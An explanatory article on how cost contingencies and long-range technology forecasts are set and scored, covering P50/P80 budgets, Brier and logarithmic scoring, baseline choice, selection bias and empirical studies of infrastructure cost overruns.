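# How accurate expert judgement is for long-range technology forecasts and cost contingencies

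## What a long-range forecast and a cost contingency are

A long-range forecast is a prediction about something ten or more years away, such as the year a technology will arrive or the price it will sell for. A cost contingency is money that planners add to a project's estimated cost because they expect to have missed something. Specialists produce both, and governments and companies commit large sums based on them. Their accuracy matters to a finance ministry deciding whether to fund a railway, and to anyone deciding how far to trust a panel of experts who name the year in which artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some capability.

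A railway budget and a forecast of fusion power each have a central value and an allowance for error. The budget has a cost estimate and a contingency, and the forecast has a best-guess year and a range of years around it. Both the central value and the allowance can later be compared with what happened. Either can be wrong without the other being wrong. For example, an estimator may be right on average and still give ranges that are far too narrow.

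A contingency differs from a long-range forecast in two ways. It covers only cost overruns, while a forecaster's range usually allows for error in both directions. It is also money set aside for the project, so its size can change the final cost, whereas a forecast of solar panel prices has far less effect on those prices.

### The parts of a project budget

Cost engineers build a budget in layers, starting with the base estimate. This is the expected cost of the labour, materials, equipment, design and site management for the work that the drawings and specifications define. *Cost Engineering Terminology* (2022), the glossary of AACE International, a professional association for cost engineers, excludes contingency, management reserve, price escalation and currency movements from the base but includes allowances. If the design is unfinished and will probably need more steel than the drawings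 show, the extra steel belongs in the base, according to the National Academy of Construction's *Contingency* (2021).

A cost contingency is money set aside for costs that are likely to arise but that nobody can yet itemise, such as errors and omissions in the estimate, small price movements, and design changes within the project's agreed scope. It does not pay for a larger building, a major strike or a natural disaster. AACE International expects the project to spend it.

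Management reserve is money that senior managers keep for purposes outside the agreed scope, or for risks that contingency handles badly. Hollmann's *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* gives the example of a 20% chance that builders will hit rock and need to blast it, at a likely cost of $50,000. If the cost could fall anywhere across a wide range, the estimator multiplies the probability by the likely cost and puts $10,000 into contingency. If the rock will cost either the full $50,000 or nothing, $10,000 will be too little or too much, and managers may prefer to hold the full $50,000 in reserve.

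Escalation is an allowance for price changes, including general inflation, between the date of the estimate and the date of spending.

The meaning of "contingency" varies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses the term for funds that the government holds for "unknown unknowns" outside a contractor's control. GAO uses "management reserve" for money that the contractor sets aside for "known unknowns" within the contract. A 10% contingency on a federal aircraft programme may therefore cover different risks from a 10% contingency on a chemical plant.

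The size of a cost overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. For example, a hypothetical project has a base estimate of 100 million and a contingency of 10 million, which makes a budget of 110 million. There is no management reserve, and all figures are in constant prices. If the project ends up costing 131 million, it is 31 million (31%) over the base estimate and 21 million (19%) over the budget. The contingency covered about a third of the growth over the base estimate.

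If a feasibility study some years earlier had put the cost at 80 million, the overrun against that estimate would be 64%. AACE International sorts estimates into five classes by how much of the project has been defined, from Class 5 (2% or less) to Class 1 (65% or more). Owners typically approve a budget based on a Class 3 estimate, made when 10% to 40% of the project has been defined. Inflation also affects the measured overrun. If 6 million of the 131 million were inflation that the constant-price budget left out, the overrun in constant prices would be 25% against the base and 14% against the budget.

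Contingency is also ambiguous in a way that causes arguments over money. It can mean the extra a project is expected to use, or a further margin in case it needs more than that. The National Research Council's *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005) illustrates the difference with valves. If past projects always installed 1.17 times as many valves as the surveyor had counted on the drawings, a buyer who counts 1,000 should order 1,170 and will use them all. If instead the ratio varies around 1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the buyer must order about 164 more (1.645 standard deviations) to have a 95% chance of not running out, and should expect to have those 164 left over.

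People call both the 170 and the 164 "contingency". Project managers tend to mean the first and plan to spend it all, while owners tend to mean the second and expect some of it back. According to the National Research Council, relatively few owners get it back, because project directors regard the money as theirs and spend any surplus on improvements. This makes budgets harder to check afterwards, because a project that spent its spare contingency on better fittings will finish exactly on budget, and its estimate will look more accurate than it was.

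### P50, P80 and the long upper tail

P50 is the final cost that a project has a 50% chance of staying below, and P80 is the final cost it has an 80% chance of staying below. An estimator who labels a budget of 110 million "P80" thinks the project has a one-in-five chance of costing more.

To get such numbers, estimators usually give each element of the project a range of possible costs, some more likely than others. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one cost at random from each range, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times. Plotting the share of totals at or below each value gives a rising curve, called the S curve. A manager can use it to find the cost at any level of confidence.

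Contingency is the cost at the chosen confidence level minus the point estimate, which is the sum of the cost elements. In an example from GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, the point estimate is $825,000, and the S curve gives about a 40% chance that this will be enough. A manager who accepts a 50% chance budgets $908,000 (P50), which includes a contingency of $83,000. Raising the chance to 70% takes a budget of $1,096,000 (P70) and a contingency of $271,000, more than three times as much.

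The steps get more expensive because cost distributions have a long upper tail. A project's cost can fall only so far, since materials such as concrete have to be paid for even if everything goes well, but bad ground, a redesign or a bankrupt supplier can each add a great deal. Counting mistakes also tend to push costs above the estimate, because a surveyor is more likely to miss an item than to count it twice. The long tail pulls the mean above the median. According to GAO's *Cost Contingency*, the mean tends to fall between the 55th and 65th percentiles. Projects with P50 budgets will therefore overrun on average even if every estimator has the distribution exactly right, because the half that go over budget miss by more than the half that come in under.

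Because of the tail, adding up the most likely cost of each part also tends to underestimate the total. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* splits the cost of 32 uncrewed aircraft into seven elements in one example. For software, the minimum is $32.3 million per aircraft, the most likely figure $35.5 million and the maximum $52.5 million. If the distribution is triangular, its mean is the average of those three figures, $40.1 million, which is $4.6 million above the most likely figure. The most likely figures for all seven elements add up to $2.47 billion for the fleet, and the simulation gives about a 15% chance that this will be enough. P50 is $2.61 billion and P80 is $2.79 billion. The total can come out low even if the experts are unbiased and right about every most likely cost.

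The curve depends on how the analyst models risk. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* represents the same aircraft's risks as separate events, each of which multiplies certain costs if it occurs. The chance that $2.47 billion will suffice then drops to about 1%, and the contingency for P80 rises from about $320 million to $610 million. Problems in complex projects tend to occur together, as the National Academy of Construction warns, so a simulation that treats risks as independent lets them offset each other and gives too narrow a range. A P80 figure therefore depends on the model behind it, and only a comparison with outcomes can show whether that model is accurate.

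Management has to choose the confidence level, because the statistics don't determine it. GAO names no level as best practice. It describes budgeting to the mean as common and suggests 70% or 80% for high-risk programmes. It also cautions that funding every project in a portfolio at P80 can push the whole portfolio above its 95th percentile, because savings on some projects offset overruns on others. Hollmann describes P50 to P70 as common among companies. The choice can greatly change the contingency. In an illustration from the National Academy of Construction, a contractor with a base cost of $2 billion needs $15 million of contingency at P60 and $120 million at P90.

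The Australian Department of Finance's *Cost Estimation* defines contingency as reflecting the residual risk that a project's backer is prepared to bear. Two owners could therefore agree on every probability and still set different contingencies. A project that uses up its contingency does not by itself show that the estimators were wrong. If they called the budget P50, they expected costs to exceed it about half the time.

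### Four kinds of technology forecast

Budgets often have technology forecasts inside them. A new aircraft costs more if its engine isn't ready, and GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* includes a warning to cost estimators about over-optimistic technology forecasts, on the grounds that a programme's advocates tend to underestimate the technical challenges. Forecasters also make such predictions on their own account, and they answer four different sorts of question:

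- Whether something will happen by a date. Will a fusion plant supply a public grid by 2045? The answer is a probability.
- When it will happen. In what year will a fusion plant first supply a public grid? The answer is a year or, better, a spread of probability over years.
- What level a technology will reach by a date. What share of sunlight will the best commercial solar panel convert in 2045?
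- At what cost. What will a kilowatt-hour of battery storage sell for in 2045?

A forecast that gives a probability for each possible arrival year also gives the probability that a technology will arrive by 2045. The year in which the cumulative probability passes 50% corresponds to P50 in a budget. Unlike a finished project, which always has a final cost, a technology may never arrive. A forecaster who thinks this possible should assign some probability to "never", which a question that asks only for a date doesn't allow.

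Arrival dates can have a long tail too. The National Research Council describes a project of ten parallel tasks, each with an even chance of finishing within two weeks. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all ten finish in that time is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or less than one in a thousand, yet many managers would expect the project to take two weeks. Much the same is true of a technology that needs several components to be ready at once, so a forecaster who uses only the typical date for each component will predict too early a year.

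A forecast of a level can also be converted into a forecast of a date, and vice versa, at least while a trend holds. Suppose a forecaster expects a price of 100 to fall by 10% a year, and it actually falls by 8%. The forecast has the price reaching 50 after 6.6 years, but it takes 8.3, an error of about 21 months. After 6.6 years the price is 58, about 16% above the forecast. Both errors come from the same mistake about the rate of decline, so it is hard to compare the accuracy of forecasters who answered different kinds of question.

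### Judgement, baselines and bias

Expert judgement is the opinion of people whose training and experience let them assess a matter better than others can. It goes into most of the numbers above, even those that look purely calculated, because the minimum and maximum costs in a simulation often come from interviews. Rothwell (2005), in *Cost Contingency as the Standard Deviation of the Cost Estimate*, says the traditional way of setting contingencies relies heavily on expert judgement.

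To tell whether expertise makes a forecast more accurate, we need to compare the expert's forecast with a baseline forecast from a mechanical rule, such as "the price will stay where it is" or "the price will keep falling at the rate of the past decade". If the expert's forecast is less accurate than the baseline, it was not useful as a forecast, even if the expert understands the technology very well.

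A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the present one. The forecaster looks at how those cases turned out before considering what is special about the new one. A metro tunnel could reasonably be grouped with other tunnels, other metros or other projects by the same city, so the forecaster has to choose. The choice is even harder for a technology without obvious predecessors.

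Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules or greater benefits than occur. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, recommends correcting for it with explicit adjustments, based where possible on data from past or similar projects. In a technology forecast, optimism means dates that are too early or prices that are too low. Forecasters can also be too pessimistic, as when a panel expects a technology decades later than it arrives.

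In strategic misrepresentation, the people proposing a project deliberately understate its cost, or overstate its benefits, to win approval. Hollmann associates it with public works, where politics and taxpayers' money are involved. Honest optimism also makes estimates too low, so an overrun alone isn't enough to tell which of the two caused it. But they call for different remedies. A reviewer can correct for honest optimism by adding the extra money similar projects have needed in the past, whereas a promoter who knows the reviewer will do this can start from a lower number.

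## How a forecast made years ago is scored

Someone has to show that an estimate was too low before anyone can argue about whether optimism or deceit was the cause. The scorer has to decide what the forecast meant, find out what happened, choose a measure of error and a baseline, and allow for how hard the question was. All of this takes judgement, so two careful people can score the same forecast differently.

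### Settling the wording and finding the outcome

A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to score with the right statistics. A 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is much harder to score. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Both examples come from *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), in which a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to find out how far to trust forecasts ten or more years ahead.

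Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check it found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Over several decades, a statistical office may also stop measuring what was forecast.

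Knowing the outcome can also bias judges. Someone who grew up with the internet will easily read the 1964 forecast as a description of it and mark it correct, while someone who thinks the futurists of the 1960s were fools can mark it wrong because the internet has no central facility. Suppose that out of 100 old forecasts, 40 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 30 are arguable. A strict judge would report a hit rate of 40%, a generous one 70%, and one who excludes the arguable cases 57%.

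Judges can limit hindsight bias by writing down what would count as success before they look up the outcome. It also helps if two judges score the forecasts separately, without knowing who made them, and publish how often they disagreed. Some bias will remain because judges can't forget which technologies succeeded.

### Measuring the error

For a cost, a price or any other quantity, the simplest measure is the signed percentage error:

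error = 100 × (outcome − forecast) ÷ forecast

A project's cost forecast is scored by its overrun, the difference between the actual and estimated cost as a percentage of the estimate. The average overrun across many projects shows bias but not the size of the typical miss, because overruns and underruns cancel. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012) found an average overrun of 16.5% across 78 projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 55% of them, by 41.3% on average, and fell below it in 44%, by 13.9% on average. The average miss, regardless of direction, was therefore about 29%.

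Percentage error is lopsided, since a cost that comes in at double the forecast counts as +100% and one that comes in at half counts as −50%. Some forecasters divide the error by the outcome instead of the forecast, so a forecast of 100 and an outcome of 150 give an error of 33% instead of 50%. For arrival dates, the natural unit of error is years early or late.

If the forecaster gave ranges, the scorer can compute interval coverage:

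coverage = number of outcomes inside their stated ranges ÷ number of ranges

About 80% of outcomes should fall inside ranges given with 80% confidence, but checking this takes many cases. Even if a perfectly calibrated estimator gives ten independent 80% ranges, six or fewer of the outcomes will fall inside them about one time in eight.

Projects are often not independent either. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a review of research on overruns, reports that of 11 hydroelectric stations built by the Swedish State Power Board, the four with the largest overruns were all designed before the oil crisis of 1973–74. Those four overruns are closer to the result of one unforeseen event than of four separate ones.

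Coverage also doesn't measure whether the ranges were useful. An estimator can score exactly 80% by giving eight very wide ranges and two very narrow ones. The interval score takes width into account by adding it to a penalty for missing the outcome. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside.

For probabilities, the two common measures are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Here both are losses, so lower is better:

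Brier loss = (p − o)²

logarithmic loss = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

A forecaster's score is the average loss over all questions. The loss on each question compares the stated probability, p, with the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Now take an invented case. One forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 9%, and it happens.

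| | Brier, 2% | Brier, 9% | Logarithmic, 2% | Logarithmic, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.960 | 0.828 | 3.91 | 2.41 |
| The event does not happen | 0.0004 | 0.0081 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Total for 100 such questions, if 5 events happen | 4.84 | 4.91 | 21.5 | 21.0 |

Under the Brier score, the two forecasters are almost equally wrong, because both said "almost certainly not" and both losses are near the maximum of 1. Their logarithmic scores differ much more, because the difference depends on the ratio between their probabilities, and the second forecaster gave the event 4.5 times the probability that the first did.

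Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 100 events, another gives 9%, and five of the events happen. The first forecaster gets a slightly better Brier score, because 2% is closer to 5% in absolute terms. The second gets a better logarithmic score, because 9% is too high by a factor of only 1.8, while 2% is too low by a factor of 2.5. Someone preparing for rare disasters therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic score. However, it gives an infinite loss to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, and no later success can offset that.

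Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they actually believe. The absolute difference between p and o lacks this property. If it were used as the loss, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely would expect to lose 0.48 by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%. With the Brier score, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.40 by saying 100%.

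### Baselines and easy questions

In the 100 questions above, both forecasters were on the right side of 50% in 95 cases. That sounds impressive until we notice that anyone could have got the same hit rate by answering "no" every time. A skill score corrects for this:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss ÷ baseline's loss)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the baseline, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. Someone who gave 5% to every question would have a total Brier loss of 4.75. With that as the baseline, the 2% forecaster's skill is about −0.02 and the 9% forecaster's is about −0.03. This baseline is unfair to them because nobody knew the 5% until the questions had resolved. A fair baseline uses only what people could have known when they made the forecasts.

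Skill also depends heavily on which baseline the scorer picks. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. If we take the true figure as 6.1 billion, the forecast was about 4% too high. A "no change" baseline would have missed by 2 billion, which gives the forecast a skill of 0.88. But extending growth of 1.8% a year from 1975 gives 6.4 billion, which is nearly as accurate as the forecast, so against that baseline the skill is only about 0.17.

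For the same reason, comparing the scores of people who answered different questions is misleading. Muehlhauser notes that weather forecasters may have better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters because weather is easier to predict. The cleanest solution is to ask everyone the same questions. If that isn't possible, the scorer can compare forecasters with random guessing, as long as the possible answers are fixed in advance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in his studies of political experts. If a question has three exhaustive answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, a random guesser has a one-in-three chance of being right.

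### The starting point for a cost overrun

A project's measured cost overrun can depend more on which estimate is used as the baseline than on anything the builders did. In June 2013 the government of New South Wales expected a light rail line through central Sydney to cost A$1.6 billion. By the time it signed the contract in December 2014, the estimate had risen to A$2.1 billion, mostly because the business case had mispriced some items and omitted others. *The rise of megaprojects* (Terrill, Emslie and Moran, 2020), a report from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the final cost at about A$3.1 billion. The overrun is 94% against the 2013 estimate and 48% against the 2014 estimate.

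The average overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Dutch estimates rose by an average of 63.4% between the first estimate and the formal decision to build. In the 37 projects where they could separate the later phases, costs rose on average another 19.7% before construction began, then came in 4.5% below the estimate made at that point. Eliasson (2024) found in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* that Swedish estimates rose by an average of 28% from early to late planning, but by only about 7% from the go-ahead to the final cost.

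Inflation can matter just as much. The Swedish hydroelectric stations overran by 82.5% before adjusting for inflation and by 21.6% after. For the same company's transformer projects, the adjustment turned a 5.1% overrun into a 0.1% underrun. The result also depends on the price index used. In Eliasson's data, Swedish construction costs rose by 14% between the 2010 and 2014 investment plans, while general prices rose by 5%. A project whose estimate rose from 100 to 114 over those years has no overrun by the construction index, but an overrun of about 9% by the general index.

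Researchers have argued for years about which estimate a project's final cost should be compared with. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, used the estimate at the time of the decision to build and found an average overrun of 28% in constant prices across 258 transport projects. They argue that legislators voting on a bridge can use only the estimate they have that day, so that estimate shows whether the vote was well informed.

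The managers of two Scandinavian sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, objected to this treatment. They wanted to start from a later budget and exclude design changes that politicians had approved, for example to protect the environment. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) said they understood why managers would not want to answer for periods when they were not in charge, but they kept the earlier baseline.

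Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) made the sharpest criticism in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. They argued that no international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build, so the starting point for measuring overruns differs between countries. The 258 projects also spanned most of a century and 20 countries, with different technologies, laws and environmental rules. They recommended measuring from the budget at contract award, which usually gives a smaller overrun. They attributed overruns largely to changes in scope as a project develops, and said that evidence for optimism or lying as the cause was missing.

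In reply, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues conceded in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that no standard governs the level of detail, and agreed that contract award is the right baseline for judging contractors. They kept the decision to build as the baseline for judging decisions, and argued that differences between countries should be studied in the data. They also denied having presented this baseline as a general standard, although the 2002 paper had called it "the international standard for measuring inaccuracy of cost estimates".

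On this narrow point, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The right starting point depends on whose performance is being judged. Someone who wants to hold politicians to their promises could start even earlier, at the first funding promise. An article in the Australian Financial Review argues for this on the grounds that the public treats an announcement as a commitment and two thirds of projects announced that early are eventually built.

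A harder problem is that the formal decision may come after the real, informal one. In 24 of the Dutch projects, construction started in the same year as the formal decision or before it. In two Dutch case studies, overruns were four to five times as large when measured from the informal decision as from the formal one.

Scope changes cause a more serious disagreement. When the Los Angeles Blue Line gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, critics could say that the final bill was for a different railway from the one forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in 2002 that promoters often leave out such items to make a project look cheap, then add them back once it is unlikely to be cancelled. In a later response, printed with *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018), Flyvbjerg added that planners underestimate scope changes in project after project,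 so the changes cannot be the root cause of overruns.

This is convincing for the Blue Line, because a planner could have known that a railway needs safe crossings. It is less convincing for the Swedish hydroelectric stations. Rising energy prices made water more valuable during the 1970s, so the owner redesigned dams and channels to capture more of it. The cost went up, but the owner got more electricity for the money. It would be better to report the full overrun and list separately the changes that someone approved for a stated benefit.

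Critics also cite an earlier Grattan Institute study of 836 Australian projects, in which 66% finished on or under budget. But most projects can finish close to budget while the programme as a whole goes well over. Terrill and colleagues found that actual costs exceeded first promises by 21% in total over two decades, and that 14% of projects accounted for 80% of the overruns.

Even a correctly measured overrun doesn't prove that the estimators were biased. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest errors would fall about equally on both sides of zero, but Eliasson points out that this fails if governments choose projects partly by their estimated cost. If ten possible roads would each cost 100 and honest estimates range from 80 to 120, a ministry that builds the road estimated at 80 gets a 25% overrun, even if the ten estimates were right on average.

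### How much old forecasts can teach

Muehlhauser reviewed past long-range forecasts and concluded that he could learn little from them, partly because of vague wording, missing data and a lack of baselines. In most of the exercises he found, forecasters also gave no probabilities or used words such as "likely", which readers interpret very differently. Calibration can't be judged without numerical probabilities, because a forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but terribly calibrated if they claimed 90%.

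Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the results. Where one method did beat another, the studies were rarely designed to show why. He also doubted that the old questions resembled his employer's, which were often about things that had never happened before.

These problems have partial solutions. Some vague forecasts can still be scored because every reasonable reading gives the same result. A panel of judges can rule on the others, though this is often too expensive. Researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from a forecaster's wording, but Muehlhauser wanted this method tested further before relying on it. Others have suggested borrowing a statistical method from exam marking that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's ability together.

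Tetlock's studies avoided most of these faults by asking precise questions and collecting numerical probabilities. But when he published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their end dates. He and his colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023.

Whether people can forecast ten years ahead depends on what they are forecasting, since nearly everyone can predict that the sun will still exist and nobody can predict a particular coin toss. Muehlhauser was looking for large and varied collections of forecasts, and he set aside studies limited to quantities with a long statistical record, such as energy prices. In those studies, the forecasts are clearly worded, the outcomes are on file and a trend can serve as the baseline. They can show whether experts beat a simple extrapolation in their own field, but they provide little evidence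 about whether experts foresee unprecedented events.

### Which forecasts get scored

People tend to argue about whether long-range forecasting works by quoting a few prescient or absurd predictions, which are weak evidence either way. If 1,000 people each pick one of 20 years at random for the arrival of a technology, about 50 will be exactly right, and those are the ones who will be remembered. A scorer can avoid this selection bias by choosing the source documents in advance and marking every forecast in them.

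Cost data also go missing selectively. Cantarelli and colleagues identified 52 Dutch tunnels and bridges but had to drop 38 because crucial figures were missing. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that such gaps make overruns look too small, since well-run projects keep better records and managers with bad results have a reason to withhold their data. In software, the average overrun can depend on whether the researcher counts abandoned projects.

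Scoring only the questions that have already resolved creates a subtler bias. Suppose a panel in 2020 gives each of 100 technologies a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. Suppose also that the panel is perfectly calibrated, so 40 of them will arrive, and that they arrive at a steady rate of two a year. After six years, 12 have arrived and 88 questions are still open, because a "by 2040" question can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Scoring just those 12 makes the panel look far too cautious despite its perfect calibration, since it gave a 40% chance to technologies that all arrived. Its average Brier loss on them is 0.36, but its loss over all 100 questions will be 0.24.

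The bias is reversed for questions such as "will this record stand until 2040?", which can resolve early only as "no". Arrival dates are biased too, because six years after a forecast the sample includes only technologies that arrived within those six years.

The same thing can happen with construction projects. Dutch projects approved before 2000 overran by 18.8% on average, while those approved later came in 18.0% under budget. The later group was only 7% of the sample, and because the data end in 2009, it contains only projects that finished within about nine years. Costs tend to grow more on projects that take longer, so the missing slower projects may well have done worse. Cantarelli and colleagues consider another possible explanation for the change, which is stricter management after a construction fraud scandal.

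One remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed. If the forecasters gave a probability for each year, a better remedy is to score every question at an intermediate date, including those where nothing has happened yet. If the panel above spread its 40% evenly over the 20 years, it implied a 12% chance of each technology arriving within six years, and 12 out of 100 did. Anyone scoring the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise with questions running as far as 2100, also has to separate questions that reached their deadlines from those that resolved early.

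## Contingencies set by fixed percentage and by expert judgement

A contingency is much easier to score than a forecast about 2100. Once a project has finished, its owner can calculate the contingency it required, which is the final cost minus the base estimate, excluding inflation and changes of scope. The owner can then compare that amount with the money set aside.

Many organisations never check whether their contingencies were accurate. For *Understanding Project Cost Contingency*, Baccarini surveyed the audience at his talk at a 2004 project management conference in Melbourne. Of the 78 who replied, 62% said that nobody reviewed the accuracy of the contingency when a project ended, and 46% said their organisation had no formal policy on contingency. Without such reviews, an estimator could repeatedly set contingencies too high or too low and not find out.

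### Adding a fixed percentage

The simplest way to set a contingency is to multiply the base estimate by a customary percentage, such as 10%. Some organisations use the same percentage for every estimate, while others lower it as the design becomes more defined. AACE International's *Guide to Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2022) gives the example of 20% for a Class 5 estimate, 15% for Class 4 and 10% for Class 3.

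In Baccarini's survey, 77% of respondents said that contingency was typically calculated as a percentage. The respondents were a small group from a single audience, and 39% of them worked in information technology. Some may also have answered yes because their risk analysis produces a percentage at the end. Still, people who chose to attend a talk on contingency probably do not use cruder methods than their colleagues who stayed away.

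Setting the contingency at a fixed percentage takes seconds, needs no data and leaves little to argue about. A company that requires 10% on every project also stops managers from reducing the contingency to get a favoured project approved.

A fixed percentage can't account for the risks of a particular project. Suppose a company is about to build a warehouse on ground it knows well and a chemical plant that uses a process nobody has run at full scale. Each has a base estimate of 50 million, but the warehouse will need 2 million of contingency and the plant will need 20 million. A flat 10% gives them 5 million each. Raising the rate to 22% would make the total right, but the warehouse would have 9 million too much and the plant 9 million too little.

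A fixed percentage also shrinks the contingency when the base estimate is too optimistic, which is when the project needs a larger one. If someone trims the base from 100 to 90 to make a project look affordable, a 10% contingency falls from 10 to 9, although it now has to cover 10 more than before. The method also attaches no probability to the budget. "Base plus 10%" could be a P50 or a P80, so nobody can check whether it is well calibrated.

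Baccarini's *Accuracy in Estimating Project Cost Construction Contingency* examines how the method performed on 48 road projects that an Australian road authority built between 1997 and 2002. It compares each project's contingency with its contract variations, which are changes during construction that alter what the owner pays the contractor. The contingency averaged 5.24% of the contract price and the variations averaged 9.92%, so on average the authority set aside only about half of what it needed. The contingency was too small on 29 of the 48 projects. These figures exclude any growth in the estimate before the contract was signed.

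Doubling the contingency to a flat 10% of the contract price would have been enough on average, but it would have left 13 projects short and most of the others with unspent money. Variations came to 10% of the contract price or less in 35 of the projects, and to more than 20% in five.

The authority varied the percentage between projects, allowing 5% or less on 26, between 5% and 10% on 16, and more than 10% on six. If its estimators had raised the contingency where they saw more risk, the projects with larger contingencies should have had larger variations. Baccarini found no significant correlation between the two. With 48 projects, a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to pass the threshold he used, so he could have missed a weak relationship, though a weak relationship wouldn't be much use for budgeting.

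This pattern extends beyond one road authority. According to Baccarini's review, *The Maturing Concept of Estimating Project Cost Contingency*, a 1991 paper on hydroelectric projects by Merrow and Schroeder reported no apparent relationship between how much contingency a project had and how much its cost grew.

### Who allows too little and who allows too much

The shortfall is much larger for big industrial plants. Hollmann reports that owners in the chemical process industries usually allow 5% to 10% for contingency, but large projects have needed 31% on average for an even chance of staying within budget. The average large project overran its approved budget, including contingency, by 21%, and one in ten overran by more than 70%. The 21% and the 31% describe the same shortfall, the first measured from the budget and the second from the base estimate. Both exclude price escalation and major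 changes of scope.

Hollmann suggests that owners may not understand the risks, or may underfund them because a proper contingency would stop the project from going ahead. The overruns alone can't distinguish between these explanations, for the reasons raised in the dispute over transport projects. Hollmann is a consultant who sells risk analysis, so he has an interest in finding that ordinary practice is bad. But the gap is a factor of three or more, which would take a lot of selective reporting to produce.

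Estimates for small projects at the same companies err in the other direction. An engineer at an operating plant may run many short jobs at once, and can't spend weeks arguing for extra money each time one goes over budget. So engineers pad their estimates, often without realising it, and the projects tend to finish under budget. If the plant returns the surplus, the main drawback is that the money was tied up for a while. If it doesn't, Hollmann says, the projects look very predictable but cost 5% to 20% more than those at a plant with better discipline and less predictable results.

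Public clients can also hold too much contingency. In *Cost Performance and Cost Contingency during Project Execution*, Hoseini, Van Veen and colleagues (2020) compared 44 Dutch flood protection projects, from the client's perspective, with 51 projects of a Dutch contractor. Measured from the last estimate before construction began, the client's contingency was on average 2.64% more than the projects required, and the contractor's was 5.41% less.

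Clients and contractors had different incentives when setting contingencies. A contractor who adds a generous contingency to a bid may lose the job to one who doesn't. The regional water boards, the clients that ran the flood projects, didn't face this risk because a national programme paid for any overrun and took back any surplus. Hoseini and colleagues attribute the client's error partly to pessimism and the contractor's partly to optimism and opportunism.

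The client's projects in the Dutch data, however, came in about 16% below their total estimates, far more than a contingency surplus of 2.64% can explain. Most of the excess must have been in the base estimates. An owner who looked only at the contingency would have concluded that the base estimates were nearly perfect.

The study covers only one client and one contractor, so it can't show that clients in general allow too much, and many of the clients building Hollmann's large plants don't. In all these cases, the error is in the direction that suits the estimator. Clients building large plants need approval and contractors need to win bids, so both allow too little. Plant engineers and water boards gain little from a low number, and they allow too much. If this is right, moving an estimator to another organisation could reverse the direction of the error without any change in the estimator's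 skill.

### The overall judgement and the risk workshop

An experienced estimator can allow for the risks of a particular project, which a fixed percentage can't do. The most basic expert method is to ask the estimator for a single number. This is quick, and the estimator can consider things that nobody has written down, such as a subcontractor's reputation. But nobody else can check the judgement, and judging by the 48 Australian roads, such adjustments may have little to do with what happens later.

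In a risk workshop, the estimator has to be more explicit. A facilitator works through a checklist with the project team, asking what could go wrong or unexpectedly well. The team enters each answer in a risk register and rates its probability and cost on a scale from very low to very high. The register may have hundreds of entries, but Hollmann advises putting numbers only on the critical ones, typically fewer than ten if the team has done its early design work well. The team multiplies the estimated probability of each critical entry by its estimated cost and adds up the results to get a contingency.

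The Commonwealth of Australia's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A* (2023), which advises people who want federal money for roads and railways, gives the example of a made-up project with a base cost of $80 million and ten risks. Three of the risks are certain to have some effect, and the rest have probabilities from 10% to 75%. Multiplying each risk's likely cost by its probability and adding the results gives about $8.3 million, or 10% of the base cost.

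One of the ten risks has a 20% chance of happening and would probably cost $5.3 million, so it adds only about $1.1 million to the sum. If it happens and goes badly, it would cost $12.4 million, one and a half times the entire contingency. The sum also uses each risk's likely cost, which leaves out the long upper tail of possible costs.

*Project Risk Costs* tested how much this matters by comparing the simple sum with simulations of the same risks, using risk models from 271 real projects. The sum was often lower than the simulated cost, which could be up to three times as high. This compares two calculations, so it can't show which was closer to the final cost. Some of the gap may come from setting the simulated cost at a higher confidence level than an average provides.

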